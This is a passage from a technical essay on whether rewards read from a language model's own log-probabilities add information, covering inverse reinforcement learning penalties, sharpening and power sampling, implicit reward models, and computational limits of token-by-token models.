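Because the rewards of a text always add up to v(start) + log π(y|x), the remaining penalty depends on how much the demonstrated responses differ in log-probability. Let Var be the variance of log π(y|x) over the demonstrated responses to a prompt. If all the reward is on the last token, the penalty is Var when v(start) is chosen to minimize it. Spreading the reward over more tokens can't reduce the penalty below Var/T, where T is the maximum number of tokens. The smallest possible penalty is therefore between Var/T and Var, and it is zero only if the policy makes all the demonstrated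 responses equally likely.

In the toy case the demonstrated texts have different frequencies, so the penalty does change the best policy. It moves the four texts closer to equal probability as λ increases.

| λ | `aa` | `ab` | `ba` | `bb` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood training) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.285 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

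But suppose a prompt has N different demonstrated responses and each occurs once. Likelihood training in function space gives each of them probability 1/N. With v(start) = log N, the penalty is already zero, so the likelihood solution is optimal for every λ. The original matching problem leads to the same conclusion. It trades a closer match to the demonstrations for more entropy, but the uniform policy over the demonstrated responses already has the highest entropy of any policy that generates only those responses.

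If γ is below one, several equally common responses can still incur a penalty, because later log-probabilities get less weight. With a single response per prompt, there is no penalty, because likelihood training gives that response probability one, and values of zero then make every implied reward along it zero.

Fine-tuning data often contain just one response to each prompt. In function space, the penalty used by Wulfmeier and colleagues would have no effect on such data. They nevertheless report more varied output, and equal or better task scores, than with likelihood training. Any effect of the penalty must therefore come from ways in which actual training differs from the function-space idealisation.

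Wulfmeier and colleagues compute v from the same logits as the policy. Because the two share parameters, an update that improves the value after one text also changes next-token probabilities after others. The starting point also matters, because likelihood training leaves a pretrained model's logits with an arbitrary offset in each state, which the penalty has to correct during fine-tuning.

The value assigned to finished texts is the only other place where the penalty has an effect. Wulfmeier and colleagues set this value to zero for every finished text, following the original method, and found that learning it brought no improvement. With γ = 1, learning one value shared by all finished texts would only shift v(start) by the same amount. Giving each finished text its own free value would remove the penalty completely, whatever the policy.

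So a penalty restricts a reward much less than a short list of features does. No value of λ forces `ab` and `ba` to be equally likely. With enough demonstrations of each text, the best policy still ranks the texts by their relative frequencies, but its probabilities are closer together than those frequencies.

### Matching states as well as tokens

Wulfmeier and colleagues offer a second argument that inverse reinforcement learning does more than likelihood training. If D is a KL divergence instead of χ², it splits into two parts:

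KL(μ_E ‖ μ_π) = KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) + demonstrations' average of KL(π_E ‖ π)

ρ is how often each state occurs, and π_E is the demonstrators' policy. Minimising the last term is likelihood training with later tokens discounted. The state term measures whether the policy reaches the same states as the demonstrators, and Wulfmeier and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning also trains the policy to match those states.

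In text generation, a state is the record of earlier token choices. A policy that matches the demonstrators' next-token probabilities in every state they visit therefore reaches every state as often as they do, which makes both terms zero. If the policy can represent those probabilities, the state term doesn't change the solution.

Suppose again that the policy is restricted, so that every token must be `a` with the same probability p. Three quarters of the demonstrations have `a` in first place and five eighths have it in second, so no p matches both. Likelihood training weights the two places equally and gives p = 11/16, or 0.688. If we count the two states in which the writer chooses a token and weight them equally, the state term counts the error on the first token a second time, because that error also affects which state comes next. The best p is then (2 · 3/4 + 5/8)/3 = 17/24, or 0.708.

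That shift depends on stopping the count at the end of the text. The formula that Wulfmeier and colleagues use for ρ sums over infinitely many steps, so a finished text keeps contributing in its final state. If the tokens are numbered from zero, an error on token i has weight (1 − γ)γⁱ in the likelihood term. The same error enters the state term at every later step, with weights that add up to γⁱ⁺¹. The second weight is γ/(1 − γ) times the first for every token, so if the final state keeps a record of the finished text, the state term is a fixed multiple of the likelihood term. Even a restricted policy then has the same optimum with or without the state term.

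The discount can still make the result differ from ordinary training. With γ = 0.99, the 101st token counts 0.37 times as much as the first, so a policy that can't match every token will fit the early ones more closely. This difference also disappears as γ approaches one.

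## Whether a reward read from a model adds to its probabilities

The endogenous reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so in theory it adds no information to the model's probabilities. It could still be useful if people tend to prefer responses the model assigns high probability, or if training the model on its own reward improves it. Li, Xu and colleagues tested both possibilities, and Li, Vu and colleagues tested the second with a modified reward.

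### Judging responses by their probability

The RM-Bench benchmark pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt, so random guessing scores 50%. Li, Xu and colleagues scored both responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and picked the one with the higher endogenous reward. They compared this method with four reward models trained on preferences, and with a method that asks the same Qwen model whether each response is good and uses its probability of "Yes" as the score.

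| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model by average | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Asking the same model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models overall without using any new preference data, but the tie comes from a large lead on chat. On mathematics and code, where a response can be clearly wrong, it is only a little better than guessing.

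The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. It picked the preferred response in 76.9% of academic cases when the prompt asked for academic answers, but in 32.0% of the same cases when the prompt was for literature and art. Any probability that depends on the prompt can change this way, so the result can be explained without a separate ability to judge responses. Still, the score is more practical than a fixed reward model because it can be adjusted through the prompt.

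These results are evidence that people often prefer text to which this model assigns high probability, but they are weaker evidence about likelihood training. The model is instruction-tuned, and developers usually tune such models on preference comparisons as well as demonstrations, so its probabilities may reflect preferences that it didn't learn from predicting text. Running the same test on the model before instruction tuning would remove that doubt.

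### The discount in the experiments

The reward in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorems. Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence later ones. With a weight wₜ on token t, the score of a response is

Σ wₜ · [log π(yₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)]

If all the weights are equal, every soft value except the first cancels. If they differ, each later V(sₜ) remains, multiplied by wₜ − wₜ₋₁. The score then changes when a constant is added to all the logits in one of these later states, even though the probabilities stay the same. For example, if the weights start at 1 and shrink by 5% per token, adding 10 to every logit for the second token lowers the score by 0.5.

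As implemented, the reward adds offsets to the model's probabilities. Likelihood training leaves these offsets arbitrary, so the equivalence gives no reason to expect them to contain useful information. Comparing this reward with a version that has the same weights but no soft values would show whether the offsets help.

On RM-Bench the weights shrank by 7% per token until they reached 3% of the first token's weight, at about the fiftieth token. In the reinforcement learning experiment, they shrank by 5% per token with no lower limit.

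### Training a model on its own reward

Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of competition problems. A frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, so the training did not use reference answers. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva.

The paper presents the result as support for its theorem about compounding errors, but the discount makes this hard to accept. The weights shrink by 5% per token, so the first 60 tokens carry 95% of the total weight, and the 301st token has about one five-millionth of the first token's weight. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and a mathematical solution normally ends with its answer. The reward therefore hardly depended on the answer of any solution longer than a few hundred tokens.

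A simpler explanation may be that the model improved by concentrating on responses to which it already gave high probability, as a sample response suggests. Before training, the model drifted from a cubic equation into Python code and a wrong numerical result. After training, it gave a short, clear solution.

### How an empty reward can change a model

As the sceptic's argument showed, reinforcement learning on a model's own log-probabilities returns the same model if reward and entropy have equal weight. In practice developers usually replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, which discourages the new policy p from moving away from the original model π. With a penalty of weight β, the objective is to maximise

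average of log π(y) − β · KL(p ‖ π)

where the average is over texts y written by p. The KL divergence also contains log π, so we can rewrite the objective as

(1 + β) · average of log π(y) + β · entropy of p

The reward now has a larger weight than the entropy, whatever the value of β. Dividing by β gives an ordinary soft-optimal problem with reward (1 + 1/β) log π(y), and its solution is

p(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

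Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and call the process sharpening. Raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them makes likely texts more likely and unlikely texts less likely, without changing which of two texts is more probable.

The table shows the effect on the likelihood solution for the eight toy demonstrations.

| KL weight β | Exponent | `aa` | `ab` | `ba` | `bb` |
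|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.865 | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.33 | 4 | 0.934 | 0.058 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The mathematics experiment used β = 0.01, which gives an exponent of 101. At that exponent, `aa` would be 2¹⁰¹ times as likely as `ab`, so the model would in practice produce only `aa`.

The figure of 101 applies to the undiscounted reward. With the discount, the exponent is 101 on the first token's probability and about 1.6 on the 101st token's, and the remaining soft values change the result further. Training also stops long before the optimum. So the formula gives the direction in which the reward pushes the model, but the actual change is much smaller.

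### Sharpening as computation

Sharpening uses only the original model. Huang and colleagues accept that self-training can't create information the model lacks, but argue that it can make existing information easier to use. Calculating the probability of a given response takes one pass through the network, whereas finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A model can therefore assign a good response a high probability relative to other responses, even though ordinary sampling rarely produces it.

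Their first experiment required no training. For seven models and several reasoning tasks, they sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every pair of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In every pair they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

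They found that choosing the response with the highest log-probability failed in two ways. When a model was weak at a task, its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, the rule chose short responses, which are more probable partly because they contain fewer tokens but leave less room for reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking the most common final answer among the samples, generally gave larger gains. Both alternatives use only the model and its samples, so the plain log-probability is not the best score available from that source, and the equivalence gives no reason to prefer it.

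Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on their own most probable responses. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 19% higher in relative terms than with greedy decoding before training. The gain on easier school mathematics was under 2%. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would if the checkpoint had been chosen in advance.

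### Sampling from a sharpened model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which sharpens it, without training the model. Their algorithm writes a response, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version with a probability based on how likely the two versions are under the sharpened distribution. With enough repetitions, the accepted responses follow that distribution. An exponent of 4 worked best for reasoning.

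They compared power sampling with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model as in the endogenous-reward experiment. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics problems with known answers.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
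| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Changing only the sampler raised the mathematics score by up to 25 points. Training on the endogenous reward raised the score on the same 500 problems by 4.4 points, from 63.0 to 67.4. The two experiments used different prompts and sampling settings, so their absolute scores are not comparable. But because changing the sampler can raise scores this much, the gain from training can't be attributed to a learned reward until someone compares the trained model with sharpened sampling from the original model.

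Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that the distribution targeted by Karan and Du is also the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the model's log-probability as the reward. Sampling requires extra computation at every use, about 8.8 times as many tokens as normal in the mathematics experiment, while training does most of the extra computation once.

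Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution separately, so it gives a different result from the power distribution, which sharpens the probabilities of whole texts. Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token texts, whose probabilities add up to 0.9 as printed. When these are rescaled to add up to 1, `ab` has probability 4/9, `ba` and `bb` have 5/18 each, and `aa` has zero. Ordinary sampling starts with `b` 5/9 of the time, although `ab` is the most probable text. With an exponent of 2, low-temperature sampling starts with `a` 39% of the time, compared with 56% under the power distribution.

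Soft values explain the difference. The power distribution is soft-optimal for the log-probability reward multiplied by the exponent. With an exponent of 1, every soft value is zero, as shown earlier. With an exponent of 2, the soft value after `a` is still zero because only one continuation is possible, but after `b` it is log(1/4 + 1/4) = log(1/2). This lowers the probability of choosing `b`, because its probability is split between two texts. Low-temperature sampling leaves out the soft values, so it doesn't account for what can follow each token.

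According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points in a text where the next token is very uncertain. The paper's method saves computation by rewriting mostly at those points.

### When sharpening helps and when it hurts

Whether sharpening improves accuracy depends on which responses the model already prefers. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact condition. Let P(k) be the probability of a correct response to a question when the exponent is k. Differentiating the formula for the sharpened distribution gives

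dP/dk = P(1 − P) · (average log π of correct responses − average log π of incorrect ones)

with both averages taken under the sharpened distribution. Sharpening therefore helps a question as long as correct responses have the higher average log-probability, and hurts it otherwise.

A model that copied the pupils who answer 7 × 8 with 54 in 60% of cases and 56 in 30% would get worse by training on its own reward. An exponent of 2 would reduce its share of correct answers from 30% to about 20%, and an exponent of 4 would reduce it to about 6%.

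The effect can also change direction. Suppose a model gives the correct response probability 0.3, one wrong response 0.4, and thirty other wrong responses 0.01 each. The correct response is more probable than the average wrong one, so mild sharpening helps by making the thirty rare errors much less likely. An exponent of 2 raises accuracy from 30% to 36%. Larger exponents mainly shift probability from the correct response to the more probable wrong one, so accuracy falls to 24% with an exponent of 4 and to 1% with an exponent of 16.

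Xiao and colleagues found that the best exponent varies from question to question. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 mathematics questions with exponents from 1 to 16. One question reached perfect accuracy at 2, while another did best at 16. The best single exponent for the whole set was 2, but its accuracy was 13 points lower than if the best exponent had been chosen for each question. Their method adjusts the exponent based on the agreement among sampled answers, and it outperformed a fixed exponent on mathematics, code and science questions.

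### Subtracting a half-trained model

Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Their reward was the fine-tuned model's log-probability minus a half-trained checkpoint's, so sharpening explains less about these experiments.

GPT-4o compared the new models' responses with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions. The new models won 55.2% to 66.8% of the comparisons and improved on all four base models. In most cases they also beat two earlier methods that use only demonstrations. Removing the subtraction reversed the result.

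| Win rate over fine-tuning (%) | With checkpoint subtracted | Log-probability only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 | 49.8, 46.4, 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 | 46.6, 44.9, 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 | 44.5, 40.3, 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 | 50.6, 48.1, 48.8 |

Without the subtraction, the reward is the log-probability, which is what the equivalence supplies. The successful signal therefore appears to have come from comparing two models, and such a comparison can contain information that the final model's probabilities lack. Suppose the half-trained checkpoint in the toy case gave `aa`, `ab`, `ba` and `bb` probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20. The second half of training then raised the probability of `aa` by a factor of 1.11 and that of `ab` by a factor of 1.25. With a small KL weight, reinforcement learning on the final model's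 log-probability alone would make the model write `aa`, while using the difference between the two models' log-probabilities would make it write `ab`.

But the subtraction also roughly cancels the log-probability reward's bias towards short texts, which Li, Vu and colleagues blame for the poor results. A fixed bonus for each token could do this without a second model. Results varied with the choice of checkpoint and were best near the halfway point, which suggests that the comparison contributes something beyond correcting for length. This evidence is not decisive, because a later checkpoint also leaves a smaller and noisier difference to learn from.

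The training procedure can also lower a win rate, so a win rate below 50% doesn't prove that the reward was bad. In one variant in the paper, the model received the same total reward at the end of the response instead of token by token. In theory this changes only the noise in the updates, because rewards given before a token don't depend on that token. Yet on Mistral-7B the variant scored 11 to 14 points lower and lost to ordinary fine-tuning on all three tests.

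Another variant kept the soft values, using log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′) as the reward. According to the formula Li, Vu and colleagues give, it did not subtract a checkpoint. They also prove that this reward and the plain log-probability produce the same average update, but the variant beat ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons and scored 8 to 14 points higher than the plain log-probability. If the formula describes what they ran, most of the apparent benefit of subtraction came from more stable training. If the run did subtract the checkpoint, the result is not evidence about the reward from a single model. The experiments don't establish which part of the reward caused the improvement.

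The two groups also disagree about discounting. Li, Vu and colleagues varied the discount factor from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results at 1 (no discount), where their theory applies. Li, Xu and colleagues used 0.93 and 0.95.

### Why wording affects these rewards

A log-probability measures how likely an exact sequence of tokens is, so it depends on wording as well as meaning. If nine in ten writers use "big" and the tenth uses "large" in the same sentence, the version with "big" gets log 9 more reward. Sharpening would then make the wording less varied without improving the content.

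In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues studied a related weakness in rewards trained on preferences. They compared two kinds of reward model built on the same network and trained on the same preference data. The implicit kind scores a response by its log-probability relative to a reference model, as in DPO. The explicit kind adds a small output layer, called a head, that turns the network's representation of the whole response into one number.

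In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, and were perfect on the original wording. When the experimenters paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Training the implicit models had apparently pushed the paraphrases in the opposite direction from the originals.

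The problem arises in a simplified case where each response is one token and training changes only the final layer, which has a separate list of weights for each token. The difference in log-probability between a preferred token and a rejected one depends only on the weights of those two tokens, because the softmax normaliser cancels. Training on that pair therefore doesn't change the difference between any two other tokens. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward then has an accuracy of 50% on tokens it has not seen. An explicit head can do better because words with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations, so what it learns about one word carries over to another.

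They also trained both kinds on two larger sets of preferences, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data and test | Log-probability reward (%) | Separate head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, same kind of data | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| General chat, paraphrased or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| General chat, tested on mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, same kind of data | 97.2 | 97.1 |
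| Mathematics, tested on differently worded mathematics | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics, tested on chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The log-probability reward did worse when the wording changed, but better when the subject changed from chat in training to mathematics and code in testing.

These rewards were learned from preferences, whereas the endogenous reward comes from ordinary text or demonstrations, so the accuracies don't carry over. The same cause may still apply, because likelihood training also adjusts the weights of particular tokens. A direct test would be to paraphrase both responses in each RM-Bench pair and measure how often the endogenous reward's ranking of the two changes.

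Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log-probability reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not generate a single valid route. This ruled out the explanation that an implicit reward performs worse because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. It also shows that comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can reveal information that sampling from it would not. Here that information came from labelled pairs. For the half-trained checkpoint, it is still unknown whether demonstrations alone can supply it.

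### An experiment to separate sharpening from new information

Average scores can't distinguish the two explanations, because sharpening raises the average whenever correct responses are more probable on enough questions. The condition found by Xiao and colleagues suggests that comparing results question by question would be a better test.

An experimenter would start with a model trained only to predict text and a set of questions with checkable answers. They would draw many samples per question and use power sampling at several exponents to find which questions sharpening helps and which it hurts. They would then train the model on its endogenous reward, using other questions. If the reward only sharpens, the trained model should improve on the questions that sharpening helps and get worse on those it hurts. If the trained model also improves on questions where every exponent above one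 reduces accuracy, sharpening the original answers can't explain the gain.

The test needs two controls. Training on some questions can change a model's behaviour on others because the same parameters produce all its answers, so a second copy should train on samples from the original model's power distribution, which sharpens the model's existing probabilities without adding new information. A third copy should train on correct answers, to confirm that the test can detect new information when it is present.

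For the reward that compares two models, the experimenter would repeat the training, replacing the half-trained checkpoint first with a fixed bonus per token and then with a checkpoint fine-tuned on unrelated demonstrations. Each version should be run with several random seeds, and response lengths should be similar across all runs. If the fixed bonus works equally well, the subtraction was mainly a correction for length. If only the original checkpoint works, the useful signal is in how fine-tuning on these demonstrations changed the model, which the final model's probabilities alone do not capture.

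## Whether the equivalence survives in networks of limited size

The equivalence holds if a model can represent any reward function or any logit function. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prefix and next token, so it can represent only some of these functions. If one network represents the reward and another the logits, the two may represent different sets of distributions over texts, so their best fits can differ. This happens easily because each logit has to include the soft value of everything that could follow.

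The toy case shows the problem when the only adjustable number is θ, for writing `a` after `a`, and every other choice is fixed at zero. If θ is a reward, raising it also makes `a` more likely as the opening token, because it raises the soft value of opening with `a`. If θ is a logit, it affects only the second token, and the two openings stay equally likely. The best fit to the eight demonstrations therefore depends on whether θ is a reward or a logit.

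| What the model can adjust | `aa` | `ab` | `ba` | `bb` | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward (best θ = log 3) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −9.94 |
| One logit (best θ = log 2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −10.75 |
| All rewards or all logits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −9.70 |

To reproduce the first row, a token-by-token model needs a logit of log 3 for `a` after `a` and a logit of log 2 for `a` as the first token.

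### A check that is easy to run and hard to plan for

Some cases require much more than one extra number. Suppose the prompt gives a target and the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The response has five tokens, each either including or skipping the next number on the list. The reward is 10 if the included numbers add up to the target and zero otherwise. Anyone can check a finished response with a few additions.

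The first token decides whether to take the 2. Its probability depends on how many correct selections include the 2 and how many don't.

| Target | Correct selections | Probability of taking the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7+8, 2+5+8, 3+5+7 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 3+5+8 | 0.0007 |
| 17 | 2+7+8, 2+3+5+7 | 0.9996 |

Changing the target by one can move this probability from almost zero to almost one. With 50 numbers, the check needs at most 49 additions, but each choice for the first token leaves 2⁴⁹ possible completions, about 560 trillion. A table of reachable sums provides a shortcut when the numbers are small, but no known shortcut works for every list of large numbers.

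### The computational argument

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem based on this kind of example. A text of length n has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ if it consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true. Any other text has weight zero. The weight of a given text is easy to compute because this only requires evaluating the formula.

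Predicting the first symbol after the formula is much harder. Any formula φ can be extended to a formula φ′ with one extra variable at the front, where φ′ is true if every variable is false, or if the extra variable is true and the others satisfy φ. The all-false assignment always satisfies φ′, so the next symbol has a well-defined probability. The probability that this symbol is "true" is above zero exactly when φ has a satisfying assignment.

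A model that computed this probability quickly would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Lin and colleagues allow the model different parameters for each text length, as long as their number grows no faster than some polynomial in the length. They don't restrict how the parameters are found, so the result holds even with unlimited data and training time. They assume only that such a family of models can't solve satisfiability, which computer scientists widely believe but nobody has proved.

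Besides their result about zero probabilities, Lin and colleagues prove that, for some easily computed weights, no compact token-by-token model can approximate the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor. This holds even for some weights that are positive for every text, so it is relevant to language models, whose softmax never outputs an exact zero. For the formula texts, any compact model that gives every valid text a positive probability must rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one.

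In the other direction, a compact token-by-token model always gives a compact score for whole texts, because one can multiply its token probabilities. So rewards and logits correspond one to one in function space, and every easily computed set of logits corresponds to an easily computed reward. But some easily computed rewards correspond to logits that no compact model can compute.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases as texts grow longer. It doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail, and Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most sets of easily checked texts cause the difficulty. Ordinary text may be easier to model than their examples, since its writers also had limited time to think. But people can plan and revise before they publish, and the finished text usually doesn't record that work.

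### What the alternatives give up

Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model, each of which is missing at most one of three useful properties.

| Kind of model | Compact parameters | Fast scoring of a given text | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token by token, with hidden symbols | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

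Token-by-token models have all three properties but can represent fewer distributions than the others. Hidden symbols help because they let a model work in a convenient order. It can choose an assignment, write a formula that the assignment satisfies, and then show the reader only the usual order, with the formula first. Scoring becomes slow because the probability of the visible text is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have produced it.

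The reasoning that many language models write before an answer plays a similar role. According to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), a token-by-token Transformer, the standard network design for language models, can compute more if it generates enough intermediate steps. But if the assumption of Lin and colleagues holds, reasoning of polynomial length can't reliably solve every case when the formula is already in the prompt, because the total computation is still polynomial.

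Hidden reasoning also changes what the log-probability reward measures. Suppose a model reaches the answer 56 by a hundred different derivations, each with probability 0.004, and the answer 54 by a single derivation with probability 0.1. The most probable answer is 56, with a total probability of 0.4, but the complete transcript with the highest reward is the derivation of 54. The equivalence still holds for transcripts if the demonstrations include the reasoning, but a transcript's probability is not a score for its answer.

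Another approach estimates what could come later before choosing each token. The models in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) use a few sampled continuations to predict the next token. On several tasks, they did better than ordinary Transformers that had more parameters.

Energy-based models avoid the problem in principle, but they are harder to train. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, they predicted new text worse than comparable token-by-token models. Lin and colleagues trained the energy-based models to distinguish real text from noise, which avoids the sum over all texts but uses data less efficiently than maximum likelihood. This inefficiency may explain the worse predictions, but so may the architecture or the optimisation. When they used an energy-based model to correct a pretrained token-by-token model, predictions improved slightly but significantly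 on all three datasets.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which many distributions are simpler to represent as energy-based models but take much more computation to sample from. Dai and Du also stress that one can combine requirements by adding energies. Adding the logits of separate policies doesn't have the same effect. In the toy case, suppose one reward assigns log 3 to `aa` and another assigns log 3 to `ab`. Together they give the four texts weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the correct policy opens with `a` with probability 3/4. Adding the opening logits of the two separate policies gives 4/5 instead, because the soft value of a sum of rewards isn't the sum of their soft values.

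These limits haven't hurt the performance of token-by-token models much so far. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these models must commit to each token in turn and can't easily revise earlier ones, yet achieve state-of-the-art results.

### How errors in the logits add up

If a network can't match the correct logits exactly, the next question is how much its errors matter. Blondel and colleagues bound the damage. Let δ be the largest difference between the network's logits and the exact logits for a given reward, over all texts-so-far and all next tokens. With at most T tokens, the KL divergence between the network's distribution over texts and the energy-based model is at most

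2Tδ

At a single state, the KL divergence between two softmaxes is the average difference between their logits minus the difference between their log normalisers. Both terms are at most δ in size, so the divergence is at most 2δ. The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which gives the factor T. The same bound holds in both directions.

The bound is very loose for small errors. The tighter limit given earlier for errors in log-probabilities, half the squared error per token, also holds for logits and gives a total of Tδ²/2. With 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, the original bound is 20 and the tighter one is 0.05. So small errors in the logits needn't add up to a large error over a long text, provided they are small everywhere.

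That condition is hard to meet, as it is in the accuracy theorem for the endogenous reward, because demonstrations alone can't ensure it. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any fixed reward and any chosen level, some Transformer brings δ below that level, though the width of its internal representations must grow with the vocabulary. This is consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, because a suitable network can exist for every text length even if its size must grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

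A separate problem is that likelihood training may produce a policy much worse than another policy the same limited network could represent. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where no model in the available class fits the true distribution. They compare the trained model's error with that of the best model in the class. With ordinary next-token likelihood training, the ratio between the two grows with the length of the text. The data contain enough information to keep this ratio constant, but with any objective in the style of next-token prediction, it grows at least in proportion to the length. This problem does not arise in function space, where the class contains the true distribution.

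### The experiment on tiny models

Blondel and colleagues tested the equivalence on models small enough to allow exact calculation. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and texts of length 4, giving 4,096 possible texts. The other had 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. They trained a causal Transformer, in which each position can use only earlier tokens, to predict the next token, and a non-causal Transformer, which processes the complete text at once, to produce one score for an energy-based model. The networks had either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The researchers trained both kinds of model by minimising the exact average loss over all possible texts, so the energy-based model needed no sampling.

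The energy-based and causal models reached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts. Their loss curves also stayed close throughout training, which the theory doesn't predict. The trained energy-based model's rewards matched the causal model's logits once the soft values were added to the rewards. Without that step, the energy-based model's score for each text didn't match the sum of the causal model's logits.

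When the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one text, however, the KL divergence went to zero but the logits still disagreed. Once a token is almost certain, its logit can change a lot with little effect on its probability. With two tokens, a logit gap of 10 gives the likelier one a probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 20 gives it almost exactly 1. The implied rewards differ by 10, although the behaviour is nearly the same. This problem affects any reward read from a trained model's logits, even when the model fits the data very well.

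Tiny vocabularies and short texts remove most of the difficulties described above. The soft value at the start of a text sums over at most 65,536 texts, compared with about 10⁹⁴ in the earlier example of 20-token texts. The larger network has more parameters than there are texts in either setting. Training also covers every text, so the experiment doesn't test what a network does with texts missing from its data.

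The choice of targets also matters. In one target, the probability of a text fell in proportion to its rank, and the other came from random scores. Neither involves a check that is easy to run but hard to plan for, so the energy-based model had no obvious advantage on either. A target built from sums like those above, with increasingly long lists, would be a harder test.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the score can come from a non-causal network, but the logits must come from a causal one, which has to represent the immediate reward and also summarise every possible future using only the past. Their equivalence doesn't account for errors in optimisation or approximation, and they leave for future work a formal comparison of how hard the two functions are to learn. They still argue that the likelihood objective isn't short-sighted. Its minimum in function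 space includes the soft values, so they attribute failures to plan to not reaching that minimum.

### When learning a reward first must give the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions under which the equivalence survives in networks of limited size. The paper deals mainly with preferences between pairs of responses. It compares direct methods such as DPO with two-stage methods, which first fit a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning to find a soft-optimal policy for it.

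Their Theorem 2.2 assumes that both stages find their exact optimum, that there is no reference model, and that the reward model can represent the total log-probability of every available policy and nothing else. The two methods then give the same policy:

1. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. The best reward is therefore the log-probability of the directly trained policy.
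2. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus finds the available policy with the smallest KL divergence from exp(R)/Z.
3. For this reward, exp(R)/Z is the directly trained policy itself. That policy is available, so the smallest divergence is zero.

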